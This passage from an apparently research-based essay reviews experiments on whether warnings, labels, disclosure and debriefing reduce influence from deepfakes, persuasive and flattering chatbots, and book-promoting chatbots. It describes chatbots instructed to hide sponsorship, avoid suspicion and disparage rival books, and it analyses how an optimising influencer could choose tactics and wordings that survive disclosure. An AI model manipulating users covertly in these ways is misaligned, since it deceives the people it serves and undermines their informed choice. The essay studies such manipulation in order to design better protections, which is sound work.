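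The second experiment, with 275 people, gives the fullest comparison. Among those who saw the fake video without a warning, 86.5 per cent judged Carter guilty because of it, compared with 47.1 per cent of those who saw it with the warning and 10.4 per cent of those who saw a version in which noise covered the confession. The flagged video therefore still had considerable influence. Even among people who said they believed a warning and knew the video was fake, 44.7 per cent relied on it to find Carter guilty.

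The warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence by this measure, and over 60 per cent judging by the average ratings of guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky rightly stress that warnings don't remove all of the influence, but a reduction of the same size counts as a success in the experiments on political chatbots.

Like an AI label on an argument, this warning is about where something came from. The origin matters here because a fabricated confession is no evidence that anybody confessed, whereas an argument can be sound even if a machine wrote it.

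It is less clear why people who accepted the warning still thought Carter was guilty. They may have been unable to disregard the confession. Or they may have treated the video as part of a story, since Carter doesn't exist and the video was almost the only information they had about him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

A larger study makes it somewhat less likely that the setting produced the whole result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 British participants a written account of a hit-and-run accident, so they had information besides the video. Most participants then watched a deepfake of a witness naming a politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake and its content "likely to be false" greatly reduced belief in the politician's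 guilt. But people who saw the warning and the video still believed in his guilt more than people who had only read the account did. The case was again fictional, and because the warning described the content only as "likely" false, some remaining suspicion could be reasonable.

### Why some warnings worked and others didn't

Any explanation has to account for differences in how the researchers ran these experiments. The table leaves out identity labels on arguments, which had no measurable effect.

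| Influence | What the notice did | When people saw it | Did researchers record people's views beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with disclosed instructions to persuade | halved the influence | before and during | yes |
| Political chatbot, general warning | roughly halved it | before | yes |
| Adviser with a hidden aim | cut it by 78 per cent | during | yes |
| Flattering chatbot | no clear effect | during | no |
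| Biased autocomplete | no measurable effect | before or after | yes, in the experiment with warnings |
| Deepfake confession | cut it by half or more | before | no |

Timing doesn't explain why some warnings worked and others didn't. The general warning about political chatbots worked although people read it only beforehand, while the warning about flattery stayed on the screen throughout and had no clear effect. Warnings about autocomplete might still work if they appeared next to the biased suggestions, a possibility Williams-Ceci raises.

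Inattention isn't a good general explanation either, because the labels about flattery changed what people thought of the chatbot. Vague wording doesn't explain the failure, since the general warning that worked in the political experiments also said only what AI models "may" do.

Differences in measurement could explain part of the result for flattery. Researchers can detect smaller changes when they know what each person thought beforehand. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only after the conversation whether they had been in the right, so differences between quarrels could have hidden a small benefit from warnings. This explanation doesn't apply to the autocomplete experiment, in which researchers had earlier opinions for comparison and still found that warnings made no difference.

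A more interesting possibility is that warnings help less against flattery than against argument. People who know that a chatbot is arguing for one side can look for flaws in its case. When a chatbot agrees with them, it is less obvious what they should do. They would have to work out the other person's side of the quarrel themselves, and they may not want to. Ibrahim and colleagues mention another study in which warnings failed to stop a flattering chatbot from making people overconfident about politics, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to personal disputes.

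The broader idea that warnings work against appeals to reason but not appeals to feelings fits the evidence less well. In the housing experiment, Orchinik and Rand randomly varied whether the chatbot used facts or emotional appeals and found no significant variation in how well warnings worked across strategies and topics. Smith and colleagues' interface also worked against a chatbot that used emotional tactics. But the interface exposed that chatbot's hidden aim, so users could have resisted the aim while still being influenced by the compliments.

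The labels about flattery disclosed no such aim. They warned that the chatbot might agree with people who were wrong, but did not say that someone had instructed it to take their side. If persuasion knowledge depends on recognising that somebody wants something, the labels may have failed because they described a fault instead of an intention. They may also have failed because flattery works differently from argument, and these experiments cannot separate the two explanations. The flattering chatbot agreed with people, discussed their own conduct and had no disclosed motive, while the political chatbots differed in all three respects.

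To separate these two explanations, researchers could have a chatbot discuss the same quarrel with every participant, taking the user's side with half and the other person's side with the rest. In each half, some people would read only that the chatbot might be biased, and others would read that it had been told to take that side. If the second notice worked equally well in both halves, the missing motive would be the more likely explanation. If it worked only when the chatbot argued against the user, people probably find agreement harder to resist.

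The difference between reading text and writing it could explain the autocomplete result, but nobody has tested this directly. One experiment used the list of arguments and the other used the warnings. To find out whether writing makes warnings ineffective, researchers would also have to warn people who only read the list.

All these results also depend largely on what people said shortly after the influence. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change her opinion may report a smaller change because she doesn't want to look gullible. This problem applies less to one measure in the housing experiment, a choice between two charities for a $100 donation, but that was only one of five items in the score. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that a notice may lose its effect once people have seen it many times.

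### Whether resisting more means judging better

A warning that helps people resist influence doesn't necessarily protect them. The chatbot in the British experiment had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence. If its facts were right, some of the people who moved only half as far may have ignored good reasons to change their minds. To show that a warning improves people's judgment, researchers would have to test it on strong and weak arguments and find that it mainly reduces the effect of the weak ones. Orchinik and Rand likewise call for research on how to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical, and on how warnings affect persuasion for good causes.

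The deepfake experiments show that warnings can make people doubt real videos as well as fake ones. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed some people a real recording of the official's confession. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered their belief in his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49, on a scale from −3 to 3, although it didn't make them significantly more likely to call the video a fake. The researchers advise against such general warnings. A false specific warning made people more inclined to think the real recording was a deepfake, which could benefit a guilty politician.

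Disclosure may also hurt honest persuaders. The people who read the British chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. Their reaction was fair, because the campaign had told its chatbot to conceal its purpose. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr worry that governments could face similar reactions if they use chatbots to inform people and build support. A health department that openly set up a chatbot to encourage vaccination might persuade fewer people and lose some goodwill, even if everything the chatbot said was true.

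## Do people take back their choices once told?

Debriefing comes closer than any warning to applying the endorsement test to real people. Researchers influence someone, tell her what they did, and see whether she stands by the result. This settles two choices the test leaves open, because it measures actual approval, given after the event. Debriefing people about biased autocomplete did not reverse the shift in their opinions, but people give up nothing by keeping an opinion. An experiment with e-books gave people something to keep or give up.

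### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software had randomly chosen a fifth of the titles they saw and marked them as sponsored, but most participants did not know this.

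One group used a search engine that put sponsored titles at the top of each page. Another used a chatbot that listed the sponsored title first but described every book neutrally. The other three groups used chatbots instructed to promote the sponsored title. These chatbots praised it, linked it to the reader's tastes and made the other four books on the list sound less appealing. This last tactic seems to have mattered most. Readers were most likely to pick the sponsored title when the chatbot added caveats about the others or described them flatly, although the researchers didn't vary these tactics themselves.

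The table gives percentages of each group.

| How people shopped | Picked a sponsored title | Noticed any bias | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4 | 11.7 | 33.1 | 31.8 |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored titles first | 26.8 | 10.7 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2 | 22.3 | 37.6 | 32.4 |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 33.8 |
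| Persuading chatbot that avoided suspicion | 40.7 | 14.6 | 38.2 | 33.0 |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored title 20 per cent of the time, so the search engine had little or no effect and the persuading chatbot had a very large one. The result was similar for all five AI models the researchers used.

People in the labelled group were told beforehand that the chatbot would promote some titles, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside those titles. They picked sponsored titles 5.7 points less often than people without labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The researchers also ran the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the labels plainly did not match the effect of warnings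 about political chatbots, which roughly halved those chatbots' influence.

One reason may be that a reader can do little with the information. Sponsorship doesn't suggest that a thriller is bad, and in this experiment it had no connection to quality because the software assigned it at random. The chatbots also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The ordinary persuading chatbot already had instructions never to mention sponsorship or its own intentions. The version in the last row was also told to avoid arousing suspicion, which halved its influence, measured as the increase over the 20 per cent expected by chance. It wrote more evenly about the five books, and fewer people noticed any bias.

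### The book or a dollar

After picking a book, each person could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which titles were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. They chose one dollar because nearly everyone in a pilot took the cash when offered two.

In each of the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points after the debriefing. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices after learning how the chatbot had influenced them.

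A fall of 5 points is larger than it sounds, because more than 60 per cent of people in these groups had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the 461 who had first kept their book, 73 gave it up after the debriefing, or about one in six. In the search group, 10 out of 133 did so. Many of the 461 had also picked a title that nobody was promoting, so the debriefing gave them little reason to reconsider. If, in the plain persuasion group, everyone who gave up a book had picked a sponsored one, and people had at first kept sponsored and other titles equally often, then more than a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book changed their minds. The true figure is probably lower, but the published totals don't separate people who picked sponsored books from those who picked others.

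People may not have been reacting to the persuasion. The share keeping the book also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had only listed sponsored titles first, and the gap between that and 5 points is small enough to be chance. Some people may have disliked learning that a chatbot had an interest in what they chose.

The fall in the labelled group was 5.0 points, as large as in the other groups. The debriefing evidently told many of these people something new despite the labels, since 60 per cent of them had reported noticing no bias at all. Many had apparently seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

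This is a weak test of endorsement, mainly because the alternative to the book was a dollar. Suppose Maria would have picked a detective novel worth $6 to her, but the chatbot steered her to another worth $3. After the debriefing she may well wish she had the first one, but she can only keep the second or trade it for a dollar, so she keeps it. Her choice shows that she prefers the book to a dollar, but she may still disapprove of how she came to have it.

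Random sponsorship weakens the test further. The sponsored title came from the same five that matched the reader's request, so on average it should have suited her about as well as the others. A real sponsor may be paying for promotion because the product is overpriced or wouldn't sell on its merits, and its customers would have more to regret. (Then again, as Salvi and colleagues point out, a real advertiser could match products to people's tastes.)

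Before the debriefing, people kept their books about equally often in every group. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had produced "genuine conviction", because people who had merely given in would have taken the cash. That doesn't follow, because if the chatbot moved people between books they would have valued about equally, the groups would have kept their books equally often whether or not anyone was convinced.

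A debriefing also could not make up for what readers had missed. Maria now knows that her novel was sponsored, but she may still not know that the detective novel was worth considering, because the chatbot dismissed it in one sentence.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists who deceive people in experiments have an ethical reason to ask whether debriefing undoes the deception. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates, in which participants received false feedback that they had done well or badly on an unfamiliar task. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the results in advance and at random, so the feedback did not reflect anyone's ability.

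People still believed the feedback to a substantial degree after being told it was false. In the second experiment, so did observers who had watched both the feedback and the debriefing. But Ross and colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, in which they discussed how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This form of mechanism disclosure was generally enough to correct people's mistaken views of themselves.

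Part of the reason seems to be that people come up with their own arguments for what they are told. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, had people read two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Some then wrote an explanation of why this should be so. The researchers revealed that the cases were invented, but people can keep believing a theory after losing the original evidence if they have thought of other reasons why it would be true, such as that bravery, or caution, helps in a fire.

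Greenspan and Loftus (2022) report that most early studies found that standard debriefings did not fully correct the effects of several kinds of deception. Researchers have since tested fuller debriefings, which explain how the false feedback worked or discuss it at length with each participant.

A reader whom a chatbot has talked into a novel could be in a similar position. The chatbot tells her that the book suits someone who likes slow-burning mysteries, and she thinks of three others she enjoyed and agrees. The debriefing discredits the chatbot, but she still has her own reasons for choosing the book. Those reasons may be good, whereas the feedback in the 1975 experiments was worthless and everybody who kept believing it was mistaken. The experiments show that people can still approve of something after a basis for their approval is discredited, but they can't show that the approval had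 no other basis.

### Defending choices that people did not make

Another group of experiments suggests that people will sometimes approve of a choice merely because they think they made it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

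People spotted the swap at once in 13 per cent of 354 trials. The figure rises to no more than 26 per cent when it includes those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made, about as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and colleagues called this **choice blindness**. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it with jams and teas. They swapped products that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

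People also often miss changes to their stated political opinions. During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) asked people for their views on 12 issues that divided the left from the right. The experimenter secretly replaced some of the answers of 113 participants with opposite ones, then asked for explanations. People corrected 22 per cent of the altered answers that they had to explain. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92 per cent of people accepted a total that put them in the wrong political camp.

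People whose answers had been altered then shifted their voting intentions towards the false total by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among those whose answers had not. One in ten of the people with altered answers switched from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other. When told the truth, many were surprised that they had argued against their own views.

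Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether such changes last. They moved some of the participants' survey answers to the other side of the scale, then asked half the participants only to confirm their answers and the other half to explain them as well. People corrected about half of the false answers. A week later, attitudes in both groups were still closer to the false answers, considerably more so among those who had explained their answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. As with the firefighters, views seem to last longer when people give their own reasons for them.

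Both Swedish teams measured people's opinions before telling them what had happened, so nobody knows how many would have kept their new views afterwards. The experiments do show that an influencer can produce sincere-sounding approval without offering any argument, if people believe the view was already theirs.

#### Challenges to choice blindness

The effect on voting has not replicated consistently in other countries. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment before an Argentine presidential election. In the in-person version, the 56 participants failed to notice most of the altered answers, but none of them changed candidate. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5 per cent of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, against 3.9 per cent of the others, a difference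 that could be due to chance. People were also less confident in the altered answers even when they didn't correct them, as though they sensed something was wrong. In the United States, by contrast, false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly, according to *Depolarizing American voters*.

A more basic objection is that people often notice the swap but don't report it. In the first of two experiments in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed each person the photograph they had not chosen eight times. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, the participants identified 84 per cent, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened, usually a sign of surprise or arousal, at swaps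 they hadn't reported.

Ten of the 41 had said nothing during the experiment. Nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight admitted making up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. Others had assumed that they pressed the wrong key. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

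Politeness and confusion probably explain a good part of choice blindness, but not all of it. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* describes an online experiment in which people still accepted some outcomes they hadn't chosen, even though the researchers had told them to watch for these. Politeness also doesn't easily explain why someone would still lean towards a false survey answer a week later.

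Under either explanation, people's stated approval is poor evidence for the endorsement test, particularly when the person asking did the influencing. People who don't notice the swap can sincerely approve of something they never chose, and those who notice but say nothing will tell an experimenter that they approve when they don't.

### What keeping the book might mean

The more charitable reading of the e-book experiment is that most people who kept a sponsored book actually wanted it. A novel is no less enjoyable because someone discovered it through an advertisement. The debriefing also gave readers no new information about the book, only about the chatbot. If Maria liked the sound of the plot before, she has no obvious reason to like it less now, so it makes sense for her to keep the book.

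The other reading is that the chatbot led Maria both to choose the book and to approve of her choice afterward. It told her that the book suited her and made the alternatives sound dull, and when she looks back, she judges the book partly by what the chatbot said. Research on belief perseverance gives this reading some support, since people tend to keep their beliefs after a debriefing that only briefly states that the source was unreliable.

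Both readings predict that people will keep the book, so this result can't show which is right. Many of the cases may also have a more ordinary explanation. Most people in the experiment preferred a dollar to a book that sold for several dollars, which suggests that they didn't care much about the book. Those who had kept it may have repeated their answer because another dollar wasn't worth thinking about, or because they wanted to seem consistent. The researchers debriefed every group, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have switched if asked again without a debriefing.

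The worry about manufactured approval is also less serious for novels than for most things. A short conversation probably changed what Maria believes about one book but not her taste in books. If the chatbot misled her, she will find out soon after she starts reading. Ruth's running app was harder to judge because it changed what she enjoyed. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to buy an insurance policy, or to change her mind about a tax, may never have an experience that corrects her, so standing by her choice after a debriefing is weaker evidence that the choice was good for her.

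Giving up the book is also ambiguous. Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall after debriefing as reactance to the manipulation, so someone could hand back a book she would have enjoyed because she disliked how the chatbot sold it. Someone else could think the chatbot behaved disgracefully but keep the book because it looked good. The choice between a book and a dollar would register that person as satisfied.

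### Measuring the outcome and the method separately

A better experiment would record readers' preferences before trying to influence them. Readers say what kind of book they want and rank five suitable titles from neutral descriptions. A few weeks later, they talk to a chatbot that promotes the title they ranked fourth. Those who pick it are randomly split into two groups. One group receives a full debriefing, which explains what the chatbot did to make the other four titles look worse and shows the neutral descriptions again. The other group receives no debriefing, to show how many people change their minds anyway. Both groups then choose again among all five titles, with nothing selected in advance and no charge for switching.

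This would show how many readers go back to an earlier favourite, but not whether the chatbot produced the approval of those who stay. To test that, the researchers need a comparison group that never talked to the chatbot. They could give each person in this group the title he or she had ranked fourth, along with any true facts the chatbot had mentioned, in plain words, and offer the same free choice. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 60 in 100 debriefed readers keep the promoted title, but only 25 in 100 of the comparison group keep theirs. The persuasion would then be responsible for much of the approval, and the debriefing would have failed to remove it. If the figure was about 60 in both groups, the chatbot had probably just introduced people to a book they were going to like. However, the chatbot's readers had all agreed to take the book, while the comparison group would include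 people who would have turned it down. The fairest solution is to debrief everyone who talked to the chatbot, give them all their fourth-ranked title, and then let them choose.

The researchers need to ask readers separately whether it was acceptable for the chatbot to talk to them that way. Because readers lose nothing by complaining, the researchers could also add a choice with consequences. Before picking a second book, each reader could choose help from the same chatbot or from one that is identical except that it promotes nothing. A reader who keeps her first book but chooses the neutral chatbot has endorsed the outcome and rejected the method, as Ruth did when she kept running but objected to the false pace.

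A useful study would ask participants about the method twice, right after the debriefing and again a month later, when they have read the book. If only those who enjoyed the book have become more forgiving, they are probably judging the method by its result.

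## How a capable influencer adapts to a duty to disclose

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose one way of influencing people and then added a notice to it. A company that must disclose its influence can change its methods in response.

A duty to disclose makes some actions less rewarding for an optimising influencer, which then searches for the best alternative. How much the duty protects people therefore depends on what else the influencer could do. It could use tactics that still work on people who know about them, look for a true disclosure that barely reduces its influence, or change people so that they later approve of what it did.

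### Tactics that survive disclosure

Suppose a property developer runs a chatbot to win support for a new tram line. The chatbot can pose as a neutral adviser that has weighed both sides. It can present many accurate facts in favour of the line and leave out the rest. Or it can ask people to picture their own journey to work by tram. The table gives invented figures for how much each tactic raises people's support on a 100-point scale.

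| Tactic | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as neutral | 13 | 6 |
| Piling up favourable facts | 10 | 9 |
| Picturing the journey | 5 | 5 |

With no duty to disclose, the developer chooses the neutral pose and gains 13 points. A researcher who adds a disclosure to the pose will find that it gains only 6, and may report that disclosure cuts the influence by more than half. But if a law requires the disclosure, the developer switches to piling up facts, which gains 9 points even when people know what the chatbot is doing. The law therefore reduces the influence from 13 points to 9, not to the 6 that the researcher measured.

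Experiments with an influencer that cannot adapt may overstate how much disclosure protects people. Let *u(t)* be the effect of tactic *t* without disclosure and *d(t)* its effect with disclosure, and assume that the influencer starts with *b*, the tactic that works best without disclosure. If it cannot change tactics, the researcher measures *u(b) − d(b)*. An influencer that can adapt will switch to whichever tactic works best under disclosure, so the actual protection is *u(b)* minus the highest value of *d(t)*. That highest value is at least *d(b)*, so the actual protection can't be greater than the researcher's figure, and it is smaller whenever another tactic beats *b* under disclosure.

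In the experiment where a purpose disclosure halved a chatbot's influence, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the chatbot the instructions that had persuaded people most in an earlier study, not ones chosen to work well alongside the disclosure. The disclosure might reduce influence less if the chatbot were adapted to it. They chose a strong persuader deliberately, and they acknowledge that other styles of persuasion may give different results. To measure the effect of adaptation, researchers could try twenty sets of instructions on people who have read the disclosure, pick the most persuasive, and test it on new participants.

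Adapting usually leaves the influencer worse off. The chatbots in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* promoted books much less successfully when they had to avoid arousing suspicion. The developer in the example also loses 4 points, so the law does some good.

Insurance agents in India adapted more crudely, by selling something else. From July 1, 2010, the regulator required them to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which combine life insurance with an investment in shares. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent trained auditors to pose as customers before and after the change. Agents recommended unit-linked policies in 80 to 90 per cent of visits before it, and in 40 to 65 per cent immediately after.

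The advice didn't improve. Agents moved from unit-linked policies to whole life policies, which also paid high commissions that agents didn't have to disclose. They were no more likely to recommend term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Anagol and colleagues calculate that term insurance plus a savings account can be worth over six times as much as a whole life policy. The size of the switch is uncertain because more of the later visits were to agents of the state-owned insurer. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimate that recommendations of unit-linked policies fell by 19 percentage points and those of whole life policies rose by 17.

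A duty covering every policy would have closed this loophole. The equivalent loophole for a chatbot is harder to close, because nobody can list all the tactics available in a conversation.

### Advisers who disclosed and then exaggerated

An influencer can also keep its tactic and push harder. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that human advisers did this after disclosing a conflict of interest, a personal stake that clashes with the duty to advise well. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jars closely before suggesting a value.

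The experimenters paid some advisers for the accuracy of the estimator's guess. They paid others more the further the guess was above the true value. For half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large type under the advice explaining how the adviser was paid.

| Average in dollars | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
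| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | 0.82 | 3.32 | 7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the note disclosed their conflict of interest. Estimators who read the note trusted the advice less, and their guesses moved about $2.50 further from it, but this didn't offset the $4.00 rise in the advice. They made larger errors and earned $1.25 a jar, compared with $1.59 without disclosure, although the difference in earnings was borderline statistically significant.

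People tended to undervalue the jars, whose true values averaged $18.16, so inflated advice often pushed guesses in the right direction. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. This made the jars an awkward test, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

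Conflicted advisers suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates without disclosure and $51,562 above them with it. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $19,000, but estimators took off only about an extra $14,000. With disclosure, estimators earned 87 cents a house instead of $1.37. Their guesses were also higher on average, though that difference could be chance.

The house experiment appeared in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. As in the original, she found little or no evidence that disclosure changed estimators' guesses or made them less accurate. But when she combined the two studies, she found that estimators earned less with disclosure.

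Other experiments have not always found this effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. In a series of studies, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019), disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought clients should come first and increased it when they thought self-interest was normal.

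Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure made lying too easy to prove. In some of them, advisers knew the true value lay within a narrow range but gave figures outside it. The experimenters then revealed the true value. An adviser who has to disclose a conflict has good reason to stop lying if the client can catch the lie in the next round. Doctors and brokers can seldom be caught this way, because their advice is usually defensible even when it is biased. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the argument seems right. It applies even more strongly to a capable influencer, which can search for claims that are misleading but not provably false.

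Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Some advisers inflate their advice because they expect the client to discount it. Disclosure also makes bias feel fairer to advisers, since the client has been warned. In one of the follow-up studies, participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it. In another, a smaller group of advisers instead toned their advice down, because they thought informed clients would dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

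Loewenstein and colleagues admit that inflating advice to compensate for disclosure isn't entirely logical. If advisers could gain by exaggerating more, they could have done so before they had to disclose. Human advisers presumably held back out of decency, and disclosure weakened their restraint. An optimiser that only maximises a score has no such restraint, so the human experiments are an imperfect guide to its behaviour. It might still exaggerate more if disclosure made that the best response. For example, if informed clients believe only half of any exaggeration, doubling it restores the original effect, at least until the claim becomes ridiculous. An AI model trained to treat users fairly could behave more like the human advisers if it had learned from people that a warning makes bias acceptable. Researchers could test this by telling a model that its users have read a disclosure and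 measuring whether its advice becomes more biased.

### Choosing among true disclosures

Most disclosure duties leave the influencer some freedom in how to word the notice. A mortgage broker could write "The lender pays us a commission if you take this loan" or "Our advice is free to you, because the lender pays us." Both are true and identify the same conflict of interest, but the second presents it as a benefit. A broker with a website could test hundreds of such sentences and keep the one that lost the fewest customers.

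Where the influencer puts a disclosure can matter as much as its wording. *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2018) reports an experiment in which people about to take a survey on their health and finances could earn an extra 50 cents by sharing their Facebook profile with the researcher. When the screen showed which option kept their profile private, 67 per cent gave up the money. In another version, they had to click a button to find out which option was private. The click was free and the answer appeared instantly, but 56 per cent never clicked, and only 40 per cent gave up the money for privacy.

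The disclosure behind the button was two words long, so its length can't have put people off. Svirsky attributes the effect to people avoiding information that would make it harder to do what they are tempted to do. He ran the experiment again at the height of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. The share choosing privacy in the version with the button rose to 58 per cent, then fell back to 46 per cent forty days later. An influencer wouldn't need to understand this psychology to find, by testing both screens, that the one with the button brought in more data.

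Timing and delivery can turn a disclosure into pressure. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice that would decide their prize. Die A was worth more than twice as much as die B, and about 92 per cent of people in pilot tests preferred it. Some advisers got a prize only if the chooser picked die B. When these advisers recommended die B, 52 per cent of choosers followed the advice if the advisers hadn't revealed their interest, and 81 per cent did if the advisers had disclosed it in writing.

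The disclosure made people trust the advice less. But they also felt more uncomfortable rejecting it, since a refusal would now suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. They felt pressure to help the adviser because they now knew what the adviser wanted. People followed the bad advice less often if the disclosure came secretly from someone else, if they chose in private, or if they had time to think before choosing.

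An influencer that could choose how to disclose its influence would do so itself, in a friendly tone, and ask for a decision immediately. Whether this would work for a chatbot depends on whether people mind offending it. Most shoppers probably wouldn't, but someone who had talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year might.

A disclosure can also win trust by seeming candid. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when advisers also had to reveal that the law required their disclosure. This agrees with the earlier finding that people kept a default more often if they believed its designers had explained it voluntarily. An influencer would therefore prefer not to mention that the law requires the disclosure.

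Regulators can dictate the wording, position and timing of the notice, but the influencer still controls everything around it. A chatbot could introduce the official text with "I want to be completely open with you", or follow it with a question about something more interesting. *Gone in 15 seconds* (2013) suggests that simple framing or misdirection can easily mute the effect of transparency. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to control part of the conversation.

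### What a perfect disclosure would still allow

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that an influencer could still gain a great deal even if it used none of these tricks and the target understood the disclosure perfectly. In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

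The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to call. He must tell the judge exactly how the investigation works and report its result honestly. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants.

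The prosecutor can do better with a less precise investigation. Suppose there are 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. He designs the investigation so that all 30 guilty defendants get the result "guilty", along with *x* of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, so when she sees the result "guilty" she puts the probability of guilt at 30/(30 + *x*). She is willing to convict if this is at least one half, so *x* can be as high as 30. (At exactly one half she is indifferent, and in the model she then does what the prosecutor wants.) The best investigation for the prosecutor therefore gives the result "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

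The table compares this with the alternatives. In the last row, the prosecutor breaks the rules by reporting "guilty" every time to a judge who wrongly believes the investigation is perfectly accurate.

| Investigation | Convicted, out of 100 | Judge's correct verdicts, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | 30 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best, fully disclosed | 60 | 70 |
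| Always reports "guilty", judge deceived | 100 | 30 |

Under the prosecutor's best disclosed investigation, the judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones in every 100 cases, so she is right 70 per cent of the time. She would have been right just as often with no investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

The prosecutor can't make the judge's decisions less accurate on average, because she could always ignore the investigation and acquit everyone. If she knows how the investigation works and trusts him to report the result, she will follow it only when doing so is at least as good as ignoring it. Disclosure combined with commitment therefore limits the harm. The deceived judge in the last row lacks this protection and is right only 30 per cent of the time.

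How well the limit works depends on the judge's standard of proof. Without an investigation, she would have let 30 guilty people go free, but with it she sends 30 innocent people to prison, which most people would consider much worse. If she insisted on being 90 per cent sure before convicting, the prosecutor could add only about 3 innocent people to the 30 guilty, and she would convict about 33 defendants instead of 60. A target who demands strong evidence is much harder to exploit, even when the disclosure stays the same.

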